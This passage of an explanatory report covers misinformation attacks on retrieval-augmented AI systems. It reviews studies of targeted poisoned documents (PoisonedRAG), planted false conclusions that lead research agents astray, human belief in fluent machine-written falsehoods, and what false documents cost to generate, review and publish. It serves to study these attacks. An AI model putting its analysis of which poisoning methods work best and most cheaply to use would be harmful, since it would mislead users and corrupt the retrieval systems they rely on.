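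This also explains why the returns diminish. Because there are only five places, a sixth false version changes nothing once five rank above the true passage. If the true passage ranks above all the false versions, adding more of the same kind will rarely produce one that outranks it.

With the combined set, DeBERTa answered 48.14% of the questions correctly, although it received the true passage for only 45.60%. Some of the correct answers must therefore have come from other passages, probably including false versions that had left the relevant answer unchanged.

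### Why the better retriever lost more

ColBERT gives each word of the question and the passage its own vector and adds up the closest matches. In the clean corpus, it found more true passages than BM25, and DeBERTa scored 5.24 points higher with ColBERT than with BM25. That lead shrank to less than a point with the human edits, and with the other four sets ColBERT did worse than BM25. The replaced names lowered DeBERTa's score by 21.13 points with ColBERT and 13.56 with BM25.

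Pan and colleagues suggest that a more accurate retriever also finds more false documents that look relevant. The retrieval figures only partly support this. With the replaced names, ColBERT returned a false answer for 50.01% of questions, only slightly more than BM25's 48.79%. Losing the true passage explains more of the gap between the retrievers, since the rate at which it appeared in the top five fell by 36 points with ColBERT and 27 with BM25.

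A likely reason is that a retriever that better recognizes the right topic also better recognizes altered passages on that topic. If the true passage and nine false versions all matched the question equally well, the true one would be in the top five half the time. ColBERT came close to that figure, returning the true passage 55% as often as in the clean corpus, while BM25 returned it 64% as often. Pan and colleagues trained ColBERT on SQuAD with randomly chosen passages as the wrong answers, so it learned to separate passages about the Super Bowl from those on other subjects, but not to tell true accounts of the game from false ones.

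### What knowing the question adds

The human editors didn't know the test questions. If their passages ranked about as well as the originals, the retrieval figures suggest that their edits changed the answer to about 60% of the questions. Someone who knows the question can make sure the false passage changes the answer.

The targeted documents lowered DeBERTa's score by 32.78 points, compared with 13.56 for the names-replaced documents, even though there were about half as many of them. The number of documents therefore can't explain the larger drop, and neither can the model that generated them, because BART-FG made both sets.

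Crowding out the true passage cannot explain the difference either. With BM25, the true passage was in the top five for about 46% of questions with both the targeted documents and the combined set, but DeBERTa scored 18.6 points lower with the targeted documents. The other passages it received were different. With the targeted documents, a false answer was in the top five for 72.86% of questions and in first place for 46.60%. With the combined set, the figures were 53.45% and 26.53%.

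One reason is probably that a targeted document can keep all the other details the question mentions, such as the name of the game, while the version with every name replaced may lose them.

The gap between the 4.14 points for human edits and the 32.78 points for targeted documents partly reflects the number of versions and whether the question was known, so it does not directly compare people with machines.

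Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, tested targeted documents with newer answering models. They took 100 questions that people had asked Google, chose a wrong answer to each, and added five false texts per question to a corpus of about 2.7 million genuine ones. GPT-4 gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions. This figure, unlike a fall in EM, counts only answers that repeat the planted falsehood.

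Zou and colleagues also tried false texts that they had not fitted to the retriever. On the same questions, these filled 48% of the top five places instead of 96%, and the success rate fell from 97% to 69%. But on a set of questions that combine several facts, the unfitted texts worked just as well. A language model wrote all the false texts, so the study doesn't show whether texts written by people would have worked less well.

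### More copies of one claim

Because machine-generated text is cheap, attackers can publish more copies of a claim, cover more questions, and revise each document more often. The experiments suggest that these three uses have quite different effects.

In PoisonedRAG, the attack's success rate rose with the number of false texts per question up to five, the number of texts the answering model received, and then leveled off. When the retriever passed on more than five texts, the success rate fell because genuine texts filled the extra places. The number of false texts is therefore best judged against the number of texts that reach the answering model. Five false texts are a tiny share of a corpus of 2.7 million, but they can be all the text the model receives about the question.

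Research agents search many times before they write a report, so a few false documents are less likely to make up everything they read. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested two open-source agents, each with three language models, on 100 research tasks. For each task, they had a model write documents supporting one false conclusion, which they checked by hand against authoritative sources. A report counted only if it endorsed the conclusion rather than just mentioning it.

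| False documents per task | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports endorsing the false conclusion (average of six setups) | 0% | 54.7% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 58.3% |

A single false document accounted for nearly all of the effect. Writing style made more difference than extra copies. With the number of documents held fixed, false documents written like research papers succeeded in 61.0% of cases, compared with 37.5% for those written like social media posts.

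The number of documents had a larger effect on Google's Gemini Deep Research. It endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three, but adding a fourth or fifth made little further difference. Zhu and colleagues had to supply the documents to Gemini directly, as local sources alongside its web search, so these figures don't show how often it would have found them itself.

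Copies can also sway the answering model without displacing true documents. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) built RAMDocs, a collection in which some questions have several right answers. The year Michael Jordan was born, for example, depends on whether the question is about the basketball player or a professor of the same name. The researchers took 200 questions with two right answers, each supported by one document, and added one to three documents that supported a false answer. They gave Llama 3.3 70B all the documents, so the true ones were always present.

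As the number of false documents rose, accuracy fell by 46%, both when the model read all the documents together and when it used an existing method for resolving conflicts between them. The scoring was strict, since a response had to include both right answers and no wrong one. A model that listed all three would get no credit, though a user would at least see the right answers.

Another RAMDocs test used no false documents. One correct answer had a single supporting document, and the other had one to three. Accuracy fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the model leaving out the answer with less support. A model can favor the claim with more supporting documents even when the other claim is equally true.

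Repetition can also outweigh the reputation of a source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models conflicting claims about invented people, places and organizations, so the models couldn't have learned the right answers in training. The claims appeared in plain tables, so the models weren't responding to better prose. The models generally preferred claims from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media users, but repeating a claim from the less credible source could reverse this preference.

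#### When twenty documents do little

More documents don't help if they rank poorly. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, took 1,000 search questions with ten web pages each and had GPT-5-nano write 20 articles per question with altered facts. They added these one at a time and recorded how many reached the top ten:

| Articles added | Share of all documents | Share of BM25's top ten | Correct answers with BM25 |
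|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 33% | 14.0% | 67.9% |
| 10 | 50% | 24.3% | 66.8% |
| 20 | 67% | 19.0% | 65.6% |

Even when the altered articles made up two thirds of the documents, accuracy fell by only 2.6 points. The answering model, also GPT-5-nano, almost never cited them. When a language model rather than BM25 ranked the documents, the altered articles made up less than 0.1% of the top ten.

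A different set of 20 machine-written articles filled 81% of BM25's top ten results. GPT-5-nano assembled them from the original web pages and included important search words. Accuracy hardly changed because the articles were mostly correct. The same number of documents can affect search results very differently, depending on how well they fit the question.

However, the test may understate the danger of false copies. An automatic judge found that 38% of the altered articles still gave the right answer. Yu and colleagues also didn't make the articles support one chosen wrong answer, as the false documents in RAMDocs and PoisonedRAG did, and twenty articles that name twenty different stadiums would be less persuasive than three that agree.

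### More questions covered

Someone who wants to cause as many wrong answers as possible would usually do better to target more questions than to publish more false documents about each one. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, five false documents on one task produced a false report 58.3% of the time, or about 0.6 false reports on average. Spreading the five over five different tasks would produce about 2.7, since each would succeed 54.7% of the time. The gain is smaller for Gemini, with an average of 0.54 false reports from three documents on one task and 0.81 from one document on each of three tasks.

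Damage grows more steadily as false documents cover more questions, because documents about different questions rarely compete. A false passage about the Super Bowl doesn't displace one about Nikola Tesla. In the SQuAD pollution study, almost every passage behind a test question had a false version. If people had edited only a random tenth of those passages, the average loss over all the questions would have been about 0.4 points instead of 4.1. Most questions on the web are about things nobody has written a false document about, so low coverage limits the damage there far more than it did in this experiment.

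Making more false versions of the same passages does not cover more questions. The combined set had twenty times as many documents as the human edits but covered the same passages, and it raised the share of questions with a false answer in BM25's top five only from 44.58% to 53.45%. To mislead people who ask about other subjects, someone has to write about those subjects, and targeted documents also require guessing what people will ask. A model can do this for thousands of questions, which would be slow and expensive by hand. This advantage doesn't help someone who cares about only one question, for which a few versions written by a person may be enough.

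### More rounds of revision

A model can also revise each document many times. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, had GPT-4.1 invent claims based on real news articles and write three pieces of evidence for each. The model then criticized and rewrote each piece up to five times. GPT-5 read a claim with its evidence and rated its belief from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or lower counted as correct. The table gives its accuracy on the subtlest claims, and on 250 false claims from existing collections of misinformation for which GPT-4.1 had produced evidence in the same way:

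| Evidence shown to GPT-5 | Subtle invented claims | Claims from existing collections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| First drafts | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| After one revision | 38.8% | 63.6% |
| After two | 29.4% | 58.8% |
| After three | 25.6% | 57.2% |
| After five | 24.6% | 54.4% |

The first drafts did little harm and even made GPT-5 more skeptical of the invented claims. The first revision cut its accuracy on those claims by 60 percentage points, and the next four lowered it by only 14 more in total. On the claims from existing collections, the first revision cut accuracy by 30 points and the next four by another 9.

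The large effect of the first revision may come more from a change in the kind of text than from polish. The first drafts were social media comments. For the claim that a solar eclipse would disrupt phones, the first draft of the evidence was a remark from someone expecting to be offline that day. After three revisions, it had become a report of interviews with astronomers on a national broadcaster. The first revision also increased the average length of the evidence from 23 words to 42. A person who set out to write a false news report might get much of this effect in a single draft.

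The test also makes GPT-5 look easier to mislead than it would be in a system that searches. Wan and colleagues gave it the evidence directly, without any retrieved documents that contradicted the claim. The accuracy figures come only from false claims, so they don't show whether GPT-5 could still tell true claims from false ones.

Adding more pieces of evidence had diminishing returns here too. A single piece that GPT-4.1 had revised three times raised GPT-5's belief score by 85.4%.

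People can also revise their work, but rarely on this scale. GPT-4.1 revised 14,400 pieces of evidence five times each, for 72,000 revisions in all. The study didn't include evidence written or revised by people, so it can't show how many rounds a model needs to match one careful human editor.

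## Testing whether people believe fluent false documents

People read false documents too, either directly or after following a link from a chatbot's answer. Researchers have tested whether people can tell that a model wrote a text, whether they can tell that the text is false, and whether reading it changes what they believe. They often merge these questions, but the answers can differ. A reader might take a machine-written report that Super Bowl 50 took place in Denver for a journalist's work but reject it because they watched the game in Santa Clara, or might recognize it as machine-written and believe it anyway.

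### People answering from true and false passages

The SQuAD pollution study gave workers on Mechanical Turk the same 500 questions that its five models answered. Each question came with the true passage and either its three false versions, one by a person and two by BART-FG, or three unrelated passages. The exact match (EM) scores, in percent, were:

| Who answered | With three unrelated passages | With three false versions | Points lost |
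|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.57 | 69.13 | 17.44 |
| DeBERTa-V3, the best model | 87.25 | 75.00 | 12.25 |

With the false versions present, people still scored higher than four of the five models, but they also lost more points than four of the five.

Some of the people's answers may have been partly right. Pan and colleagues also report F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the accepted answer, and people's F1 scores fell by only 13.15 points. But F1 also gives credit to some false answers. For example, "Bank of America Stadium" earns a third of full credit because it shares one word with the accepted answer, "Levi's Stadium."

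The test shows that contradictory passages make questions harder for people, but it can't show that fluent writing was the reason, because all the false passages were lightly edited Wikipedia prose, with no clumsy versions for comparison. The study also doesn't report which false passage people's wrong answers came from, so it can't show whether the human or the machine edits misled them more. And a worker who has to answer from four conflicting passages may copy one of them without believing it.

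### Can people tell that a model wrote it?

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, asked people about source and truth separately. They collected 220 tweets on 11 topics, such as vaccine safety, climate change and the flat Earth. Twitter users had written half of them and GPT-3 the other half, and half of each group were true. The 697 participants, whom the researchers recruited through Facebook ads, saw one tweet per topic. They judged whether it was accurate and whether a person or an AI had written it:

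| Tweets | Judged accurate | Judged human-written | Average time to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, by Twitter users | 72% | 67% | 29.1 seconds |
| True, by GPT-3 | 84% | 66% | 21.0 seconds |
| False, by Twitter users | 8% | 60% | 23.3 seconds |
| False, by GPT-3 | 11% | 60% | 19.9 seconds |

Participants called most tweets human-written, and did so equally often for tweets by people and by GPT-3. They therefore could not tell the two apart, at least in texts this short.

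Longer texts give people more evidence, but that doesn't seem to help much. In Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), *LLM or Human?*, 33 readers with training in machine learning made 98 guesses about whether a person had written a research abstract, a model had written it, or a model had edited a person's version. They got 35 right, about what random guessing would produce. Of the 33 abstracts that a model had written in full, they recognized three.

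In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked participants to rate the source and authenticity of news texts on separate scales from 0 to 100. Six models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o, wrote the machine texts. Over 2,318 judgments, the average source ratings for human and machine texts differed by 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

This is weaker evidence than the number of judgments suggests, because about 98% of the texts were machine-written. If the judgments were divided in the same proportion, only about 46 concerned human text, and the true difference could be as large as 0.3 standard deviations. The reported number of judgments also conflicts with the paper's statement that 1,054 participants each rated at least five texts, which would make at least 5,270 judgments. The paper's conclusion agrees with those of the other two experiments but adds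 little to them.

People may fail to recognize machine text partly because they expect it to read badly. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts and tended to assume that a person had written the one that was easier to read, but they found the human text easier to read in only about 30% of cases.

### Can people tell that it is false?

Participants in the Twitter experiment believed 11% of GPT-3's false tweets and 8% of those written by Twitter users. Spitale and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 disinforms better than people do, though they call the effect small. But participants also believed far more of GPT-3's true tweets. The gap in belief between true and false tweets was 73 percentage points for GPT-3 and 64 for Twitter users, so people were better at telling truth from falsehood when GPT-3 had written both. GPT-3's style seems to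 have made tweets more believable in general, especially true ones.

The GPT-3 and human tweets also differed in content as well as style. The researchers asked GPT-3 for tweets explaining, for example, why climate change is real, but they found the human tweets by searching Twitter, and these didn't make matching claims. A tweet written to explain one point is probably easier to judge than a remark taken out of a conversation. This could explain why people judged the GPT-3 tweets faster, since the difference in time was not due to length.

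Chen and Shu came closer to holding the claim constant. Ten Mechanical Turk workers read false political stories by people and versions of such stories by ChatGPT, along with other machine-written falsehoods. They labeled each item "factual" or "nonfactual" from reading alone. On average, they caught the following shares:

| Text | Items | Recognized as false |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written false stories | 100 | 40.7% |
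| ChatGPT paraphrases | 50 | 38.4% |
| ChatGPT rewrites meant to be more convincing | 50 | 24.2% |
| ChatGPT stories based on the opening sentences | 50 | 21.4% |
| News that ChatGPT invented when asked for "a piece of news" | 100 | 9.6% |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference. Six of the ten workers did worse on the paraphrases than on the human stories, and four did better. Instructing the model to be convincing, serious and calm made a large difference, and nine of the ten did worse on those rewrites. This suggests that the requested style matters more than whether a model did the writing.

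One weakness is that the workers mostly compared different stories, because Chen and Shu drew the items at random to avoid showing the same story in several versions. Their significance test is based on the ten workers and doesn't allow for the chance that the 50 rewritten stories happened to be more believable. The low score for invented news is less alarming than it looks, because the errors in it are mostly in names, dates and quotations, which readers can't check from the text alone.

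The collection contains no true stories, and the workers might have rejected 40% of those too. If so, their rejecting 40.7% of the human-written falsehoods would not show that they can detect falsehood, and the lower rates for the rewrites would mean only that the calm style makes people less suspicious. The Twitter experiment, which included true texts, found a general shift of this kind.

Detection rates differed far more between the two experiments than between human and machine texts within either one. People caught about 90% of the false tweets but only about 40% of the false political stories. The tweets repeated falsehoods that many participants would have heard before, such as a link between vaccines and autism. Prior knowledge of the subject probably affects detection much more than whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

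It is less clear whether experience with false news helps. Loth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29 between participants' self-reported familiarity with fake news and their accuracy in judging authenticity, which accounts for about 8% of the variation in accuracy. But *Industrialized Deception* (2026), by the same team, reports that familiarity is associated with more suspicion and only negligibly with accuracy. Both papers report that people tire. In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy fell after about 30 texts, and participants increasingly called everything fake.

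### Does it change what people believe?

A reader can misjudge a story in a quiz without caring about it. To measure belief, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, summarized the main claims of six articles from covert Russian or Iranian campaigns. One claim was that Saudi Arabia had committed to help fund the US–Mexico border wall. GPT-3 wrote three articles on each topic, using a sentence or two from the original and three unrelated propaganda articles as models of style. In December 2021, 8,221 US adults each read articles on two of the topics and also gave their opinion on the other four without reading about them.

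| What people read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles after a person improved the instructions | 46.4% |
| The best of three GPT-3 articles per topic, with improved instructions | 52.7% |

Both the original propaganda and GPT-3's articles had a large effect. The propaganda did slightly better, but more than half of its 3.9-point lead came from two of GPT-3's 18 articles, which never made the claim they were supposed to support. Without those two, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

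The 52.7% in the last row is probably too high. The researchers chose the best article by how many people agreed after reading it, so chance may have raised its score. They couldn't make the same selection for human-written propaganda because they had only one article per topic. A fairer test would choose the best article with one group of people and measure its effect on another.

In the experiment, an article's claim and how clearly it was stated seem to have mattered more than polish. Only 52.4% of readers thought the original propaganda was well written, and some of it contained typos and grammatical errors. Readers rated GPT-3's articles at least as highly for writing quality and trustworthiness, but those articles didn't persuade more people. The survey measured agreement right after reading, with no opposing article, so the persuasive effect may be smaller or shorter-lived outside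 the survey.

Propagandists have also used models in practice. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. The site mostly copied articles from other outlets until September 2023, when it began using GPT-3 to rewrite them. In a survey experiment, the rewritten articles were as persuasive as the earlier ones. But the site also changed its sources at that time, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rewriting from the effect of the choice of stories.

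### Why easy reading can feel like truth

Psychologists have good reason to expect fluent text to be convincing, because people treat how easy a claim is to take in as a sign that it is true. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that this is partly sensible, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. But people are poor at noticing where the ease comes from. A clear color contrast, as in the experiment with black and yellow statements, can also make a claim seem true, although it has no bearing on whether the claim is true.

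Most of the evidence comes from studies of repetition. In a typical experiment, people read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate the truth of those statements and new ones, and they rate the repeated ones as truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that people rated statements as truer the more often they had seen them.

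Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They measured the effect by g, the difference between the average ratings of repeated and new statements divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a g of 0.37 means that the average repeated statement is rated higher than about 64% of new ones.

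| Studies | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.44 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 |
| Repetition in the same words | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Repetition in other words | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 |
| People only read or heard the statements at first | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| People judged their truth at first | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| People got a sign at first that the statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 |

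Repeating a claim in different words raised belief at least as much as repeating it exactly, although the difference wasn't statistically reliable and only 16 of the 366 measurements involved rewording. This matters for machine-written falsehoods because a model can easily generate many wordings of one claim. A person who sees several of them may believe the claim more, even without noticing the repetition.

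The effect nearly disappeared when people had to judge truth from the start. Participants in experiments like Chen and Shu's have to do this, so the results may underestimate how much false information people absorb when they read casually.

These results may not carry over from repetition to polished prose. Ye and colleagues describe a rival explanation, in which repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory and people judge a claim by how well those links fit together. If that is the main cause, good writing wouldn't make a falsehood much more believable to someone who sees it once. The color experiment is more relevant to a single reading because it changed how easy the text was to read without repeating anything.

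*Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) applies the fluency account to models. Good prose used to take effort, so it was some evidence of the writer's care, but a model can now produce it with almost no effort. In an experiment with 81 people, fluent hallucinations got an average rating of 6.28 and true texts 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. This result is consistent with the account, but to show that fluency was responsible, researchers have to compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same falsehood.

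A video experiment in *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) shows how difficult it is to change fluency alone. Reducing the clarity of a video made it harder to process and lowered its credibility from 6.2 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale. But 126 people thought someone had altered the blurred version, compared with 22 for the clear one, so it may have lost credibility because it looked tampered with. Clumsy text could similarly arouse suspicion because it looks like a scam, not because it is hard to read.

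### Is machine-written text easier to read?

The fluency account applies to machine-written falsehoods only if people find machine text easier to process. Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, provide an interesting test. They took 1,498 false claims about COVID-19, each with an article by professional fact-checkers, and had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral write their own explanations of the claims. One of their measures of difficulty was the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

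$$\text{grade}=0.39\cdot\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}+11.8\cdot\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}-15.59$$

With 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word, a text gets a grade of 9.9. At 1.7 syllables per word, the grade rises to 12.3.

By this measure, the models' explanations were harder to read than the fact-checkers' articles, and a separate program scored them as less certain. Yet when 99 people compared pairs of articles without knowing that AI was involved, they preferred the machine version for clarity in 62.2% of 495 comparisons. They found the machine version more persuasive in 61.8% and the human version more persuasive in 29.1%.

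Flesch–Kincaid measures only the length of words and sentences, so an article with its sentences in random order would get the same grade. The participants judged organization and tone, and good organization can evidently make up for longer words. They praised the machine articles for starting with the main point, leaving out side issues and keeping a neutral tone, and they found some of the human articles scattered or angry.

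The machine-generated articles may have scored lower for certainty partly because they were shorter. Zhou and colleagues scored every paragraph for certainty and kept the highest score for each article. The human articles averaged 765 words and the machine ones 335, and an article with more paragraphs has more chances of a high score. For the comparison by readers, the researchers used only human articles about as long as the machine ones, so the difference in certainty may have been smaller in the texts that people read.

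Machine text doesn't always score as harder to read, either. In a study by Palmer and Spirling, model-written arguments about US politics were generally easier to read than human ones, according to *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues of experiments published up to October 2025. The result probably depends on the model, the instructions and the human writers used for comparison.

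How readable people find a text seems to affect their confidence. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), people who edited research abstracts were more confident in their edits when they started from an AI-written version. Most of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how readable people found the text. Reviewers accepted the edited abstracts about equally often whichever version the editors had started from.

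These experiments suggest that people often find machine text easier to follow, even when it scores as harder on a readability formula. But the COVID-19 articles corrected false claims, and the readers judged style without checking the facts. A well-organized falsehood might have the same appeal, whether a machine or a skilled editor organized it.

### When a chatbot writes the answer

The false documents that misled answering models most were numbered lists of ten restatements, which did not look natural to people. A chatbot can turn such a list into one smooth sentence for its user, so the list's style affects that user only through its effect on the chatbot's answer.

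Rewriting by models can also make a claim sound more reliable. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), models passed scientific texts from one to the next, and people rated the texts before and after 101 steps. Credibility ratings rose by 0.5 to 1 point on a seven-point scale, whether the texts started out cautious or assertive. Cautious wording tended to become more assertive. If a chatbot does the same, a rumor in a source could become a plain statement in the answer. But a chatbot usually rewrites its sources only once, so the effect of a single answer may be much smaller. People's stated intentions also didn't change in proportion to credibility.

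Citations could protect people who open the sources, but they can also reassure those who don't. Readers of the COVID-19 explanations saw references to reputable organizations as a sign of professionalism, and Zhou and colleagues note that this helped the models even when the references were wrong or didn't exist. Opening a link doesn't always help, because it may lead to a false document that confirms what the chatbot said. The person then reads the same claim a second time in different words, and this kind of repetition makes people more likely to judge a claim true.

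The effect of a document's style on people therefore depends on how many of them open it. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 people an answer based on a false page, and one in ten opens the page. If machine wording makes three more readers in 100 believe the page, the difference found with tweets, then three more of the 1,000 people believe it. If machine wording instead makes the chatbot repeat the claim in three more answers out of 100, 30 more people read the falsehood.

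## Working out what each false document costs

Two of the pollution studies report the cost of their false documents, and those written by a model were far cheaper than those written by people. The model's price advantage has grown since then. However, these prices cover only the writing, and anyone who wants to mislead a retrieval-augmented system has other expenses.

### The price of one document

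For the SQuAD pollution study, Pan and colleagues paid workers $1.00 for each false passage. A passage took five minutes on average, which works out to $12 an hour, and the full set of about 2,000 cost about $2,000. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* puts the cost of a 200-word false document at $0.01 to $0.04 in 2023, counting only OpenAI's fees for GPT-3.5. At those prices, a person cost 25 to 100 times as much as the model, and $2,000 would have bought 50,000 to 200,000 machine-generated documents.

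To redo the sum for December 2026, we need the current prices. Companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, and charge less for the text a model reads (input) than for the text it writes (output):

$$\text{cost}=\frac{\text{input tokens}\times\text{input price}+\text{output tokens}\times\text{output price}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model, and Anthropic's page *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists the same prices for that model. A token is about 0.75 English words, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, so a 200-word document takes about 267 tokens. If the instruction takes another 100, one document costs (100 × 0.10 + 267 × 0.50) / 1,000,000, or about $0.00014. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists two stronger models, one for everyday work at $2 for input and $10 for output, and the company's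 most capable one at $8 and $40.

| Writer | Cost per document | Times cheaper than a person | Documents for $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, SQuAD pollution study | $1.00 | – | 2,000 |
| GPT-3.5, 2023 | $0.01 to $0.04 | 25 to 100 | 50,000 to 200,000 |
| OpenAI's most capable model, 2026 | $0.011 | 87 | 174,000 |
| OpenAI's everyday model, 2026 | $0.0029 | 350 | 700,000 |
| GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5, 2026 | $0.00014 | 7,000 | 14 million |

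A document from the most capable model costs about as much as one from GPT-3.5 did in 2023. It may cost more, because many models reason at length before they answer, and companies bill that reasoning as output. A thousand tokens of reasoning would add $0.04 with the most capable model and $0.0005 with the cheapest.

The big savings are on the cheaper models, whose prices are still falling quickly. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) describes a July cut of roughly 80% that brought GPT-5.6 Luna's output price down to $1.20. By late September, Luna's successor cost $0.50.

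These ratios are rough because the person edited an existing passage, while the model wrote a new document. The $1.00 also leaves out the time of the three graduate students who checked the passages, and the model's price leaves out the researchers' time. The ratios also depend on what the person is paid. Investigative reporters found wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour in Russian propaganda operations. Five minutes of work at those wages costs $0.12 to $0.79. GPT-3.5 would then have been only 3 to 79 times cheaper in 2023, though the cheapest models of 2026 would still be about 800 to 5,500 times cheaper.

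### What the savings can buy

Extra documents aimed at the same question soon stop adding much damage, so fourteen million documents would not do 7,000 times as much damage as 2,000. In PoisonedRAG, the success rate leveled off at about five documents per question. At five per question, $2,000 buys enough documents for 400 questions at the workers' rate. It would have bought enough for 10,000 to 40,000 questions with GPT-3.5 in 2023, and it buys enough for about 2.8 million with the cheapest models now.

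Using a model to write the five documents for a single question saves less than $5, so the savings matter mainly when the falsehoods cover many questions, topics or languages. Wei and colleagues point out that models can translate a false story and adapt it to local readers. A person would need translators to publish a false Super Bowl report in 50 languages, while the cheapest models could write all 50 versions for less than two cents, even if other languages took twice as many tokens as English.

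### Paying someone to check the output

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared the cost of propaganda posts that people write with the cost of posts that a model writes and a person approves. Using a model is cheaper when

$$\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L}+IC\right)\frac{1}{p}<\frac{w}{L}$$

where w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, and α is how many times faster a person can review a post than write one. IC is the fee for one output, and p is the share of outputs that are good enough to use.

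The wages and writing speeds come from reports on the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda company, and a later operation that appears to be linked to it. Using the middle values of Musser's ranges, a worker earns $5.47 and writes 15 posts an hour, so each post costs $0.36. Reviewing a model's output is six times as fast as writing a post, so it costs $0.06, and generating the output adds $0.01. If three in four outputs are usable, each usable post costs about $0.09, roughly a quarter of the cost of writing one by hand.

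Musser ran 10,000 random combinations of such values. On average, the model saved money once a quarter of its outputs were usable, although the threshold ranged from 12% to 51%. With three quarters usable, the average saving was about $3 million on a campaign of 10 million posts. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

Most of the remaining cost is the reviewer's pay. In the example with middle values, a free model would lower the cost per usable post only from $0.094 to $0.081. The fall in model prices since 2023 has therefore saved little money for an operation in which a person reads every post before it goes out.

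The same reasoning changes the result for the Wikipedia passages. If checking a machine-written passage takes a sixth of the time needed to edit one by hand, each check costs $0.17. If three in four passages are usable, each usable one costs $0.22, and $2,000 buys about 9,000 of them instead of 14 million unchecked passages. The model is then 4.5 times cheaper than a person, rather than 7,000 times. The reviewing speed is the least certain of these numbers, because Musser based its range on programmers using AI code suggestions.

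Whether a person needs to check the documents depends on how much a bad one would hurt the attacker. When GPT-5-nano wrote articles with altered facts, 38% failed because they still gave the right answer. If 38% of the cheapest documents were useless, each useful one would still cost only $0.00023. A simple program can also confirm that the planted answer appears in the text, though not that the text supports it. Musser considers full automation workable for campaigns that only aim to distract people, where the quality of each post doesn't matter. Human checking is more worthwhile when one absurd page could expose a whole site as fake.

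AI companies can raise propagandists' costs by detecting them and closing their accounts. In Musser's model, each closure takes up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time. If three quarters of the outputs are usable and human writers are the only alternative, the company would have to catch about 4% of outputs to make the model not worth using. But propagandists can switch to a freely downloadable model that nobody monitors. If 70% of that model's outputs are usable, monitoring the company's model can add at most about $740,000, on average, to the cost of 10 million posts.

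### Getting a document onto the web and into search results

In most of the pollution experiments, the researchers put the false documents straight into the corpus, so publishing them cost nothing. On the web, someone has to set up a site or get access to an existing one. A search engine then has to find the page, keep it in its index and rank it high enough for a system to retrieve it.

These costs can easily exceed the cost of writing. In an invented example, a site costs $10 a year and can hold 100 false pages before it looks like spam, so each page costs $0.10, about 700 times the price of generating one with the cheapest models. Musser leaves the corresponding social media costs out of the calculation but notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than producing the posts.

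Reputation is harder to mass-produce. One common measure is PageRank, which scores a site higher when other high-scoring sites link to it. Visokay and colleagues divided websites into six tiers by this score. Across their snapshots from 2019 to 2026, the top tier of about 900 sites held 4.2% of the pages and 30.2% of the total PageRank. The bottom tier, which contains 90% of all sites, held 38.0% of the pages and 21.3% of the PageRank. The average page in the top tier therefore had about 13 times the PageRank of the average page in the bottom tier. A new site with thousands of machine-written pages starts with few links, however good the writing is.

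Attackers can get around this by posting on a discussion site that already ranks well, or by editing an encyclopedia that anyone can change. They can also take over expired web addresses and change what appears there, a risk mentioned in the GPT-3.5 pollution study. When a system searches a company's internal files, links may not affect the ranking at all, and the main obstacle is getting access.

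### Was writing the bottleneck?

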